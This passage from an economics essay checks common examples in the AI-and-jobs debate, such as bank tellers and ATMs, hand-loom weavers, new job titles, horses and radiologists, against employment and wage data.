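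One standard deviation more exposure reduced the average worker's earnings by about 2% over the next five years. The loss was more than twice as large for workers who had been among the best paid in their occupation and industry, larger for older workers, and similar for workers with and without a college degree. Kogan and colleagues attribute the pattern to skills tied to the old technology, which lose value when the new one arrives. Breakthroughs in a worker's industry that did not resemble the worker's own tasks raised earnings, especially for the best paid.

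The 2% figure combines all kinds of technology. The 2023 version separates labour-saving technologies, which do the work for people, from labour-augmenting ones, which make them more productive. Labour-saving technologies reduced the earnings of blue-collar and white-collar workers of all ages, and Kogan and colleagues also found that exposed workers were more likely to lose their jobs. Labour-augmenting technologies raised the total wages of the affected groups, mainly by increasing employment. New entrants earned more, but existing workers earned less, particularly older, better-paid and white-collar workers.

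Bessen or Atkinson and Wu would count an occupation of that second kind as a success because it grew, but many of the people who worked in it when the technology arrived would disagree. At the Brookings discussion, Schmidt described the mechanism as a redistribution of jobs from older, expensive workers to younger ones.

Kerr cited a Swedish study by Per-Anders Edin and co-authors that followed people from 1986 to 2013. It compared those whose original occupation later lost at least a quarter of its jobs with similar people in other occupations. Those who started in the shrinking occupations worked about 2.1% fewer years and earned about 5% less. People who had started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost around 10% of earnings, whereas in Kogan's result the best paid lost most. The two studies measure different things, because an occupation can shrink for reasons other than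 technology. Edin and his co-authors also chose the shrinking occupations by their outcome, which suits a study of how decline affects workers.

### What the samples still miss

Patents cover many more inventions than people remember, but they omit unpatented improvements. Part of the time savings recorded in the Hand and Machine Labor study came from dividing work among specialists, and most such reorganisation would not be patented. Schmidt conceded that many advances in AI are not patentable either.

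Failed inventions raise a different problem in each project. Liu and colleagues' exposure measure counts every patent equally, so a device that nobody bought contributes as much as the automatic telephone exchange. This probably blurs the measured effect. The earlier Kogan draft uses only breakthrough patents, identified as those unlike earlier patents and similar to later ones. Because a patent's influence on later inventors is visible only in hindsight, this is a mild form of selecting on the outcome, and a forecaster would not know which of this year's patents qualify.

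The task lists are weakest for the oldest jobs. For firemen in 1940, the sources that the language model listed included a city's annual report from that year, but also Wikipedia and two modern job advertisements. Liu and colleagues compared their lists with official descriptions from 1939, 1977 and 2010 and found that the lists matched the descriptions much more closely than random pairs of occupations would match each other. They had no comparable descriptions for earlier decades. Repeating the work with two other language models shows how much the results depend on the lists. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure on ten-year employment growth, in percentage points, without holding concentration fixed.

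| Model that wrote the task lists | 1850–1920 | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | −6.3 | −4.7 | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o without web search | −1.7 | −1.0 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −10.3 |

All three sets of lists agree about the recent period. For the earlier two periods, only the lists written with web search give an effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for the middle period look more consistent when concentration is held fixed, with losses of 15, 15 and 7 points. Liu and colleagues chose the first model because it could search the web, which is a good reason. They also observe that the other two models' lists predict employment somewhat less well before 1920. It would be a mistake to prefer a set of lists because it predicts employment better, since the strength of that link is what the study is meant to measure.

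The sample also misses occupations without their own census code, such as bowling alley pinsetters. Occupations with a code drop out once a census counts no workers in them, because growth is measured as a logarithm and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Their earlier declines still count, so the omission is probably small for occupations that faded over several decades but serious for any that vanished within a single decade.

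### Total employment

These estimates don't show whether technology raised or lowered the total number of jobs. Suppose a highly exposed occupation grew 13 points less than a less exposed one. They may have grown by 5% and 18%, or shrunk by 20% and 7%. The estimate would be the same in both cases, because the terms for each census year remove any change common to all occupations. Liu and colleagues call this the "missing intercept" problem.

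Adrien Auclert and David Romer suggested filling the gap with assumptions about how many people would want to work at different wages. Papanikolaou replied that there was too little evidence to choose those assumptions well. Jón Steinsson defended leaving out total work. In economists' usual benchmark, higher pay makes work more attractive but also lets people afford more leisure, and the two effects cancel. Anyone who predicts a lasting change in total work has to explain why these effects would not cancel.

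Reviews of existing research come closer to addressing total employment. In *Technology and jobs*, Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2023) searched systematically for empirical studies of technology and employment over roughly the last four decades. They reviewed 127 studies, according to their VoxEU summary, *The fear of technology-driven unemployment and its empirical base*. They sorted the studies by technology, such as robots or information technology, and by the effect examined: the replacement of workers, the creation of new work, the extra jobs that arise when higher real incomes increase spending, or the net result.

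More studies supported the job-creating effects than the replacement effect, and studies of net employment reported gains more often than losses. Hötte and colleagues concluded that fears of widespread technological unemployment lack an empirical basis, though blue-collar workers had suffered. The jobs created by information technology differed in kind from those it eliminated and went mostly to highly skilled, non-routine and service workers.

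Counting studies does not account for the size of the effects they find. If three studies each find a gain of 1,000 jobs and a fourth finds a loss of 100,000, the count is three to one in favour of technology. The count also includes every paper on the same robots in the same country, but leaves out technologies that no economist has studied. A review of the last four decades also excludes the hand spinners.

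Newer reviews cover only AI, and their results depend heavily on their search rules. *Impacts of generative artificial intelligence on the future of labor market* describes a search of six databases, including Scopus and Google Scholar, for phrases such as "Future of work" and "ChatGPT", which produced 14 articles. According to the website Live in the Future, Nassim Dehouche's May 2026 review covers 94 empirical studies and gives a median fall of 23% in advertisements for entry-level and mid-level software jobs in rich countries between 2022 and 2024. Interest rates also rose sharply in those years, which discouraged hiring. Advertisements for one occupation can indicate whether demand for it fell, but not how the total number of jobs changed.

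## Checking the bank teller story

People who argue about AI and jobs often cite bank tellers and rarely cite an average across thousands of occupations. The bank teller example has good records and a long history, so it is a useful first test of how a popular case holds up under the checks described so far.

JD Vance, the US vice president, called the bank teller story the example he always gives in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, which RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) linked to on 21 May 2025. He said people in the 1970s predicted that automated teller machines (ATMs) would put hundreds of thousands of tellers out of work. Instead, he said, "we have more bank tellers today than we did when the ATM was created", and they do more productive work for pretty good wages. He made a looser claim in a speech two months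 earlier, when The Washington Times (2025) reported him as saying that more people now work in customer service in the financial sector than when the ATM was invented.

Bank of America's economists told a fuller version of the story in April 2026. As Lichtenberg describes their report, cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, moved tellers into sales and customer service, and employed more tellers in total.

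The academic version comes largely from Bessen, who wrote in October 2016 that the cash machine "may be more a representative example than an exception". He based this on a broader finding that, since 1980, employment had grown faster in occupations that used computers more, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. Other occupations in the same industries lost work to these occupations, which reduced the net gain to 0.45% a year. He also listed similar cases. Barcode scanners, for example, reduced cashiers' checkout times by 18–19%, but the number of cashiers still grew.

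In the best-known objection, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, the essayist David Oks (2026) agrees that cash machines did not reduce the number of tellers but argues that mobile banking later did.

### How cash machines could have saved teller jobs

Oks takes his account of the mechanism from the economist David Autor. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Banks had a strong reason to install the machines because a transaction cost them 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

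The two percentages do not quite produce an increase. The number of tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each, so a one-third cut per branch combined with 40% more branches gives

(2/3) × 1.4 = 0.93,

or about 7% fewer tellers. Branches would have had to grow by 50% to break even. Oks also gives a fall from 21 tellers per branch to about 13, which would require 62% more branches. Both of Autor's figures are "more than", and the second covers only urban branches, so the true total could have gone slightly up or slightly down. On these numbers the new branches made up for most of the lost work, and it is hard to get much more out of them than that.

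Cash machines were also not the only reason for the new branches. Autor mentions deregulation in passing. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) gives it more weight, noting that many states relaxed their limits on branches, both within and between states, in the 1980s and 1990s. The size of the machines' effect depends on how many of the new branches they caused, which can't be worked out from the total number of tellers. If the machines caused all the extra branches, they reduced teller jobs by about 7%. If deregulation would have produced the same branches anyway, each with as many tellers as before, teller jobs would have grown by 40% without the machines, and the machines reduced them by a third.

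Most of the growth in tellers also came too early for cash machines to explain it. The first American machine opened on Long Island in 1969, but by Oks's figures there were only about 31 machines per million Americans in 1975, compared with 1,135 in 2000. Citibank made its first big investment in them in 1977, and customers at a branch in Queens mostly preferred to queue for a teller. Using the government's household survey, Leon (1982) reported in *Occupational winners and losers* that the number of tellers rose 84%, from 288,000 in 1972 to 531,000 in 1980, while total employment grew 19%. Bessen attributes part of the surge in bank employment in those years to deregulation, and adds that bank employment fell again during the savings and loan crisis and through the 1990s.

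A chart that starts in 1970 shows cash machines and tellers increasing together, but in the first decade the machines were too rare to have had much effect on teller numbers. From roughly 1980 to 2010, when the machines spread, the number of tellers was broadly stable. That was still a much better outcome than many people expected.

### After 2010

Oks continues the count past where most people stop, giving 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of 51% in twelve years. He attributes the fall to the smartphone, which let customers check balances and deposit cheques without visiting a branch. Commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%. Bank of America's economists still tell the reassuring version of the story, although the bank closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

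His figures match the official series, FRED's *Employed full time*, but his choice of years makes the fall look steeper. The number of tellers fell by 49,000, or 15%, between 2010 and 2011 alone. Some of that drop may be sampling error, since the numbers jump around in other years too. From 2011 to 2023 the number fell 42%, to 163,000, then recovered a little to 183,000 in 2025.

The full-time figures also leave out part-time tellers, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes in its survey of employers. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* lists 538,890 tellers, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 544,150. Its estimate for May 2023 was 340,820, which is 37% fewer than in 2011 but more than twice Oks's latest figure. Another count, on Data USA's *Tellers* page, fell by 38% between 2014 and 2024, while the full-time series fell by 39%. The rates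 of decline are fairly similar across these sources, even though the totals differ widely.

The cause is harder to establish than the fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational guide, *Tellers*, also attributes the fall to online banking, mobile deposits and branch closures. But smartphones reached the whole country at about the same time, so there is no comparison group like the cities that waited years for dial telephones. The nearest equivalent is Oks's observation that most of the closures were in wealthier areas, which were more likely to take up digital banking first. Those areas may have differed in other ways.

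The effect of phones also depended on legal changes. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits a 2003 law, the Check 21 Act, with helping people to deposit cheques by phone, yet still uses tellers as a hopeful example. About 40% of the loss in Oks's figures came between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic kept people out of branches. The pandemic may have hastened closures that phones would have caused later, though the counts alone can't show that.

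Cash machines may also eliminate more teller jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects newer machines to issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and it expects video kiosks to let one teller serve several branches. It projects 13% fewer teller jobs by 2035.

### More tellers than in 1970, or fewer?

There are fewer bank tellers now than in 1970, by the most comparable figures. The Census Bureau counted 135,000 tellers in 1960 and 253,000 in 1970, the year after the first American cash machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 224,000 people worked as tellers in 2025, full-time or part-time, based on a survey of households. But its occupational guide, which relies mainly on data from employers, gives 339,200 teller jobs for the same year. Vance's claim that there are more tellers now is wrong if both figures come from households, but right if the 2025 figure comes from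 employers.

| What is compared | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 census and 2025 household survey | 253,000 | 224,000 | −11% |
| 1970 census and 2025 employer-based estimate | 253,000 | 339,200 | +34% |
| Household survey, 1972 and 2025 | 288,000 | 224,000 | −22% |
| Household survey, 1980 and 2025 | 531,000 | 224,000 | −58% |
| Employer survey, 2011 and 2023 | 544,150 | 340,820 | −37% |
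| Full-time employees, 2010 and 2022 | 332,000 | 164,000 | −51% |
| Full-time employees, 2011 and 2023 | 283,000 | 163,000 | −42% |

The third row is probably the fairest test because both numbers come from the same survey, although occupation definitions have changed since 1972. Tellers were 0.35% of all workers in 1972 and 0.14% in 2025.

The two kinds of survey differ because they ask different people. A household survey records how workers, or the people they live with, describe their main job. An employer survey records the jobs that businesses report. Someone with part-time teller jobs at two banks counts once in the first and twice in the second. A teller who describes herself as a banker or a customer service representative may drop out of the household count, which could easily be common because banks have spent decades turning tellers into salespeople. It is unclear which survey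 is more accurate. A comparison over fifty years needs the same kind of survey at both ends, and the employer figures above go back only to 2003.

The figures also differ in smaller ways. The 1970 census figure includes tellers who were looking for work, so it is slightly too high to compare with counts of employed tellers. The 2025 household average leaves out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. Some sources also round up considerably. The University of Michigan Ford School's case study *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, both well above the official counts given here.

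Oks also overstates his correction. He writes that there are "far fewer" tellers than when the cash machine was created, but his data start in 2000. There are far fewer tellers than in 1980, when the machines were beginning to spread, but the fall since 1970 is modest.

Vance's remark about pay is easier to check. The median teller earned $43,030 in May 2025, about 16% less than the median for all workers.

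### Three lessons from the same case

Oks concludes that workers lose their jobs when a technology creates a new way of providing a service, but seldom when it takes over tasks within the old one. The cash machine did part of a teller's work inside a system of branches, so banks found other uses for tellers, whereas the phone made the branch unnecessary. He therefore expects AI to displace few workers while companies use it as a substitute employee in jobs designed for people, and many more once they build organisations around it.

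This fits tellers well, but not some of the other cases. Elevator operators and local telephone operators lost their work to machines that did the same task within the same service. Oks could reply that letting callers connect themselves was a new way of running a telephone service. But if any technology that eliminates jobs counts as a new system, no outcome could contradict the rule, so it can't predict anything. To test it, someone would have to sort technologies into the two groups without looking at what happened to employment, and Oks has not done this.

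Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford professor who co-wrote the 47% estimate, has a different explanation. According to the summary in Feedbagel's *AI automation anxiety*, he thinks AI will pass work from employees to customers and create a "self-service economy", so asking whether a machine can do a job is the wrong question. Like Oks, he thinks it is premature to take reassurance from the teller story. In his terms, the cash machine and the banking app both shift tellers' work to customers, and the app shifts more of it.

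Bessen drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He treats self-service as a change in who does the work rather than as automation, and he saw no particular reason to expect large job losses overall. He may be right about the total amount of work, but the customer's share is unpaid and does not appear in employment figures. Oddly, his count of automated occupations would probably leave out tellers even if phones eliminated all of them.

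Employment has both fallen and risen in occupations affected by self-service. Leon's list of the ten occupations that lost the most workers between 1972 and 1980 includes garage workers and petrol station attendants, in years when self-service pumps were spreading. The number of cashiers, many of whom worked in self-service shops, rose from 988,000 to 1,554,000. Frey identifies a way jobs can disappear, but someone using this argument for a forecast would still need to know how often they do.

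Adam Schickling, chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, gives the most optimistic of the three readings. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, accepts the second half of the teller story and reports that only 9% of bank customers used branches as their main way of banking in 2025, down from 36% in 2007. But he thinks AI is still closer to its "ATM phase than the mobile banking phase". As evidence, he cites that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally kept pace with employment in other occupations, layoffs remain low, and the slowdown in hiring is not concentrated in the most exposed occupations.

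That is reasonable evidence about the period up to August 2026, but tellers are a poor guide to what it implies for the future. Full-time teller employment reached its highest recorded level, 342,000, in 2007, the year Apple introduced the iPhone, and steady employment until then did not signal the decline that followed. The analogy also holds only if AI, like the cash machine, does limited harm until some further change comes along. Bank of America's economists are less sure of that. They describe agentic AI, which carries out long tasks by itself, as a "more structurally disruptive force", so the second phase might come from the same technology as the first.

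### Tellers in a fair sample

American bank tellers provide two cases, one for cash machines and one for mobile banking. Cash machines spread between about 1980 and 2010, and tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but total teller employment held roughly steady, helped by deregulation. Mobile banking spread after 2010, and the number of teller jobs fell by 37% between 2011 and 2023, or about 32% per decade. Neither case counts as an extinction, but the second belongs to a fairly small group with bad outcomes, since only about 15% of the occupations in Handel's data shrank by even a quarter per decade.

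Treating them as one case would hide the second. Even the forty-year follow-up recommended earlier would have been too short, because counting from the 1970 census, it would have ended in 2010. It is safer to start a new case whenever a new technology reaches the occupation.

These counts don't follow individual tellers, so they can't show how incumbents fared in either period. The decline may not have meant mass dismissals, since tellers tend to be young and often leave the job. In the household survey, the median teller in 2025 was under 31, against about 42 for office workers generally. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave, while the number of tellers shrinks by about 4,500 a year. If there were few dismissals, most of the loss falls on entrants, who find fewer jobs available. That remains a guess without a study like the one of telephone operators.

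The example became popular after teller employment had peaked. In June 2011 President Barack Obama was still using cash machines as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers, which was wrong about the previous thirty years. Matt Yglesias wrote about tellers in *Slate* that December. Bessen's book and a magazine article followed in 2015, and economists and bloggers took up the example. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, cited it to explain why he was a "denier" about technology destroying jobs. That year there were 209,000 full-time tellers, 39% below the 2007 peak.

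Part of the problem was old data. In October 2016, Bessen wrote that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2.0% a year since 2000. The official full-time series grew by 1.9% a year from 2000 to 2010 but shrank by an average of 1% a year from 2000 to 2016, so his figures probably ended around 2010.

Nobody seems to have counted how often people used the example each year, so the evidence for when it became popular is a handful of well-known mentions. It may have become popular late because an occupation's survival makes a good story only after decades, and the story then takes years to get from data to books to speeches. By then, another technology has had decades to arrive. Vance was still telling the story in 2025, about fifteen years after the number of tellers began to fall.

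## Checking the other common examples

Weavers, new job titles, horses and radiologists also come up regularly in arguments about AI and work. Weavers are unusual among these examples because both optimists and pessimists cite them.

### Weavers

The economics writer Noah Smith uses power looms to reassure people in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), writing that the looms replaced master weavers but created work for the technicians and engineers who kept them running. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) treats the same machine as a warning, because cotton profits and output boomed while weavers' wages collapsed and stayed low for decades. Bessen gives the most optimistic account, in which machines took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth and the number of weaving jobs still grew.

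The British evidence on hand-loom weavers is unusually good for the period. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) draws it together from the work of earlier economic historians, including Robert Allen's research on the weavers and his index of consumer prices. The table gives the paper's figures for the cotton industry, with weekly earnings in old pence (d), of which twelve made a shilling.

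| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Their earnings | Factory cotton workers | Their earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | no figure | 60,000 | no figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 90,000 | 121d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 126,000 | 124d |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | 75d | no figure | no figure |

The number of hand-loom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1830, so job counts alone would make the trade look successful. But weekly earnings fell by more than two-thirds between 1806 and 1830, and by 1820 a weaver's pay bought about a quarter of what it had at its peak before 1800. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income would buy, averaging flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and found that it fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had a reason to exaggerate, but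 witnesses with no sympathy for them described much the same decline.

Most hand-loom weavers had no better job to go to. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and a factory job paid half what a hand-loom weaver had earned in 1806. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline. Weavers left the trade slowly until factory work expanded in the 1820s.

Spinning machines created the golden age of weaving by producing a flood of cheap yarn. Between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week, and thousands of people, including former spinners, took up the loom. According to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, the example of spinning led many economists of the day to expect that every new machine would be just as painless. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons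 in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though nobody has found the moment when it did.

Ricardo's generation had therefore generalised from one recent, well-known case about forty years before anyone could see how it ended. That case also left out the hand spinners whom Schneider studied.

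The alarming version also has a weakness, because earnings fell before there were many power looms. Britain had about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. A power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom in the first decade of the century, and up to seven and a half times as fast by the mid-1820s. So the looms of 1820 could do the work of 14,000 to 106,000 hand looms, or 6% to 31% of the industry's capacity. Hand-loom earnings had already dropped by 59% in fourteen years, and the piece rates paid in Bolton had been falling since 1800, when almost nobody wove cotton in a factory. A small amount of cheap cloth can push down the price of the rest, so the looms may have done more harm than their share suggests. But weaving was also easy to learn, and the number of weavers had grown rapidly. Overcrowding probably caused a good part of the early fall. The power loom better explains what happened after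 1820, as the number of looms rose to 100,000 by 1833.

Both versions are true because they cover different people. Bessen counts everyone who weaves, over a century, with evidence mainly from American mills. The hand-loom weavers of 1806 were not the people working power looms in 1890, and they did not live to share in the growth. The British warning covers that first generation over about thirty years. The hand-loom trade nearly vanished once it finally began to shrink.

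Bessen's version also depends on its end date. Weaving jobs grew because buyers responded to each price cut by buying much more cloth, but people eventually have enough. American textile employment fell steeply in the twentieth century while machines kept improving. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012) finds that changes in the relative prices of labour and machinery account for little of the nineteenth-century saving of labour, so mill owners were not simply replacing expensive workers with cheaper machines.

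### New job titles

According to Lichtenberg, the central argument of the April 2026 report by Bank of America's economists was that 60% of the jobs in the United States today did not exist in 1940, so the economy can be expected to overcome this disruption too by creating new kinds of jobs.

The figure comes from Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, and the original claim is narrower. They estimated that roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940 to the index its coders use. When coders keep meeting a title that fits none of the existing entries, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" entered in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010, but Autor and colleagues say that workers did these jobs in earlier decades. The Wright brothers called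 themselves aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition.

Autor and colleagues found the new titles by comparing each edition of the index with the one before, using software that tolerates small differences in wording, and then removing false matches by hand. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already in the index.

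The index does not show how many people hold each title, so they had to estimate it:

workers in new titles = (new titles in the occupation ÷ all titles in the occupation) × workers in the occupation.

If an occupation has 100 titles, 60 of them new, and a million workers, the formula counts 600,000 people in new work. That assumes new titles have as many workers on average as old ones. Autor and colleagues tested this on the 1940 census, for which the original written answers survive. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in those titles, but the increase was less than one for one. Their 60% estimate is an approximation, as they say, and it may be somewhat high.

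The economist Jeffrey Lin, whose method Autor and colleagues extended, reported much smaller numbers. His numbers cover new titles from a single decade, while the 60% includes titles added over 78 years. Lin also used different lists. His published data identify new titles in the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and in the 2000 census classification. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report Lin's results and extract decade-by-decade shares from Autor and colleagues' data.

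| Year | Lin | Autor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | no figure | 9.7% |
| 1950 | no figure | 26.7% |
| 1980 | 8.5% | not reported |
| 1990 | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| 2000 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| 2018 | no figure | 9.9% (titles added since 2000) |

Most of the gap between Lin's figures and the famous 60% comes from the different lengths of time they cover. If new titles took 8.5% of employment every decade for 78 years, half of all workers would end up in titles that didn't exist at the start. At 4.4% a decade, it would be 30%. Reaching 60% takes about 11% a decade.

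More worryingly, Lin's share in the table nearly halved between 1990 and 2000, while the other tripled. A writer could use Lin's series to argue that the creation of new work was slowing down and the other to argue that it was speeding up.

The figure for 1950 is also odd because, as Esposito and Zhang note, it partly reflects a reorganisation of the index. When editors split, rename or rearrange entries, a comparison with the previous edition turns up titles that look new but describe existing jobs, and checking by hand may not catch them all. If the true share for the 1940s was nearer 10%, and the decades compound in the simple way assumed above, the total since 1940 would fall from 60% to about 51%. This calculation is rough, but the claim of a "majority" may depend on how editors arranged one edition of a reference book.

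None of this affects the main difficulty with using the figure as comfort. It looks back from the people at work in 2018 and asks how old their titles are. It does not include anyone who lost work along the way. The Census Bureau does not systematically remove dead titles from the index, since somebody may still write one on a form, and Autor and colleagues say that the index is therefore unsuitable for measuring which work became obsolete. Three invented economies, each starting with 100 workers, all end with 60% of workers in new titles:

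| Economy | Still in old titles | In new titles | Total at the end | Old jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 100 | 150 | 250 | 0 |
| Stable | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Shrinking | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The real economy was closest to the first row. American employment rose from about 47 million in 1940 to about 156 million in 2018. If 40% of workers in 2018 held old titles, they numbered about 62 million, more than the whole 1940 workforce. Old kinds of work therefore grew overall, and much of the new work employed additional people rather than displaced ones. Some occupations still collapsed, and the 60% figure doesn't measure where their workers went.

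Autor and colleagues' other findings are less reassuring than the 60% figure. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since 1980, it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, for people without degrees, in low-paid services. Using patents, they also found that inventions that improve what an occupation produces led to new job titles and more employment, while inventions that do its tasks led to less employment and no new titles. The harm from task-replacing inventions seems to have grown in the past four decades, though they caution that their measures are too crude to be sure. A forecaster would need to know which kind of invention AI is before applying the 60% figure to it.

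### Horses

Lichtenberg's article on the Bank of America report includes a photograph of a farmer ploughing with a horse, captioned "Will work go the way of this job, or of this animal?"

The economist Wassily Leontief, whose 1980s forecast of office employment with Faye Duchin came up earlier, made the comparison famous. He argued in 1983 that people would become less important in production, as horses had in farming, where tractors first reduced their role and then eliminated it.

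The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by almost nine-tenths, from a peak of about 26 million between 1915 and 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The Department of Agriculture then stopped its annual count, so horses dropped out of the record much as small occupations drop out of the census. The number of horses later recovered to several million, mostly for riding and sport, which is a kind of reinstatement.

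The usual account of how machines replaced horses starts when the number of horses peaked, so it leaves out the earlier growth. The United States had just over 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 20 million by 1900, even though steam engines spread widely during that time. Railways took over long journeys but created a lot of short-distance hauling to and from stations. In 1900, an observer could have cited horses as proof that machines create work for what they seem to replace, and this would have remained true of horses for about another fifteen years.

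One reply to Leontief is that horses, unlike people, cannot retrain. A horse can pull a plough, a cart or a tram, but all of these jobs use muscle, and engines came to supply it more cheaply in every one. People can do many different things, and the young women who would have become telephone operators found work as secretaries and waitresses instead. This reply fits the history better than the others do, but as a forecast it assumes that people will still be able to do enough things more cheaply than machines can, which Leontief's followers doubt.

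Another is that horses own nothing, while people own houses, pensions and shares. If machines became enormously productive, their owners would become rich. That is true, but income from property gives no reason for wages to hold up, and it would do little for someone whose only valuable possession is the ability to work.

The third reply is that workers, unlike horses, are also customers. But spending doesn't necessarily create jobs, since the owners of machines can spend money too, and they need not spend it on anything people make. The reply is still partly right, because customers may want a human nurse, teacher or musician even when a machine would be cheaper. Horses never created that kind of demand for the work of other horses.

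Leontief's defenders can accept most of this, because the comparison is only about the price of labour. A farmer keeps a horse as long as its work is worth more than its feed and stabling, and the tractor lowered the value of that work below the cost of keeping the horse. As the economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed. Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that people can always gain by specialising in whatever they are relatively least bad at. This principle implies that some paid work will exist, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

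I would grant Leontief that much, as would most economists, but it is only a possibility. The horse is almost useless as evidence of how often it happens, because it is a single case that became famous for ending in near-extinction. It also combines falling demand with a falling population, which are separate for people. Owners bred fewer horses when demand fell, so the population shrank, but workers who lose their value remain alive and keep looking for work.

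For that reason, the hand-loom weavers are a better precedent for Leontief's mechanism. Their numbers held steady for decades while their pay fell towards subsistence. They also illustrate its limits better, because British wages rose over the following generations.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most.

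Ten years later, the optimists are the ones using the example. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, says the pessimists confused the task of reading scans with the whole job. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, uses radiologists to show that AI can affect a job without replacing the people in it, though he adds that it may eventually replace them.

The number of American radiologists has certainly grown. Sources disagree about how much:

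| Source | Who counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* | practising radiologists | 2010–2022 | 34,328 to 38,306 (+12%) |
| Imaging Technology News (2024) | radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people | 2014–2023 | 30,723 to 36,024 (+17%) |
| Christoph Herpfer, an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed | active radiologists | ten years to 2026 | about +10% |

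HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* gives another count of Medicare-enrolled radiologists, 37,482 in 2023. The number of radiologists per 100,000 people grew less, from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022.

Pay is stronger and more recent evidence. Radiologists' average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000, in a survey by the medical website Medscape. The average for all doctors in the same survey rose 3%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physician compensation up 3% in 2025, but not all specialties saw raises*. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports a different survey, in which radiologists' pay rose 6.6%, the ninth highest rise of any specialty. In May 2026 a recruitment site listed 7,469 open posts, equal to about a fifth of the workforce, although some of the advertisements may be for the same job. Of those posts, 1,470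 had been open for more than 60 days.

Those vacancies also make the headcount a poor test of Hinton's forecast. Hospitals would hire more radiologists if they could find them, so the number at work depends largely on how many finish training. AI could remove much of the work before any radiologist became surplus. Specialist training also takes about five years, so even if every student had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the count would have barely moved until about 2021. Students did not take it, and training posts rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025.

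Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, gives three reasons why radiologists were still in demand as of September 2025. The first is that software beats doctors on standard tests but does worse in hospitals. Its accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. In an earlier case, software was helping to read about 74% of American mammograms by 2010, yet a study of clinics that adopted an early version found that doctors ordered 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

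The second reason is legal. Autonomous software has to pass a much harder approval test than software that assists a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

The third is that radiologists do more than interpret images. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which they spent 36% of their time on interpretation. A commenter objected that the total time includes meals, personal time, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never perform, so a typical radiologist probably spends much more of the working day on images. The objection seems right insofar as the 36% can't show that most of the job is safe.

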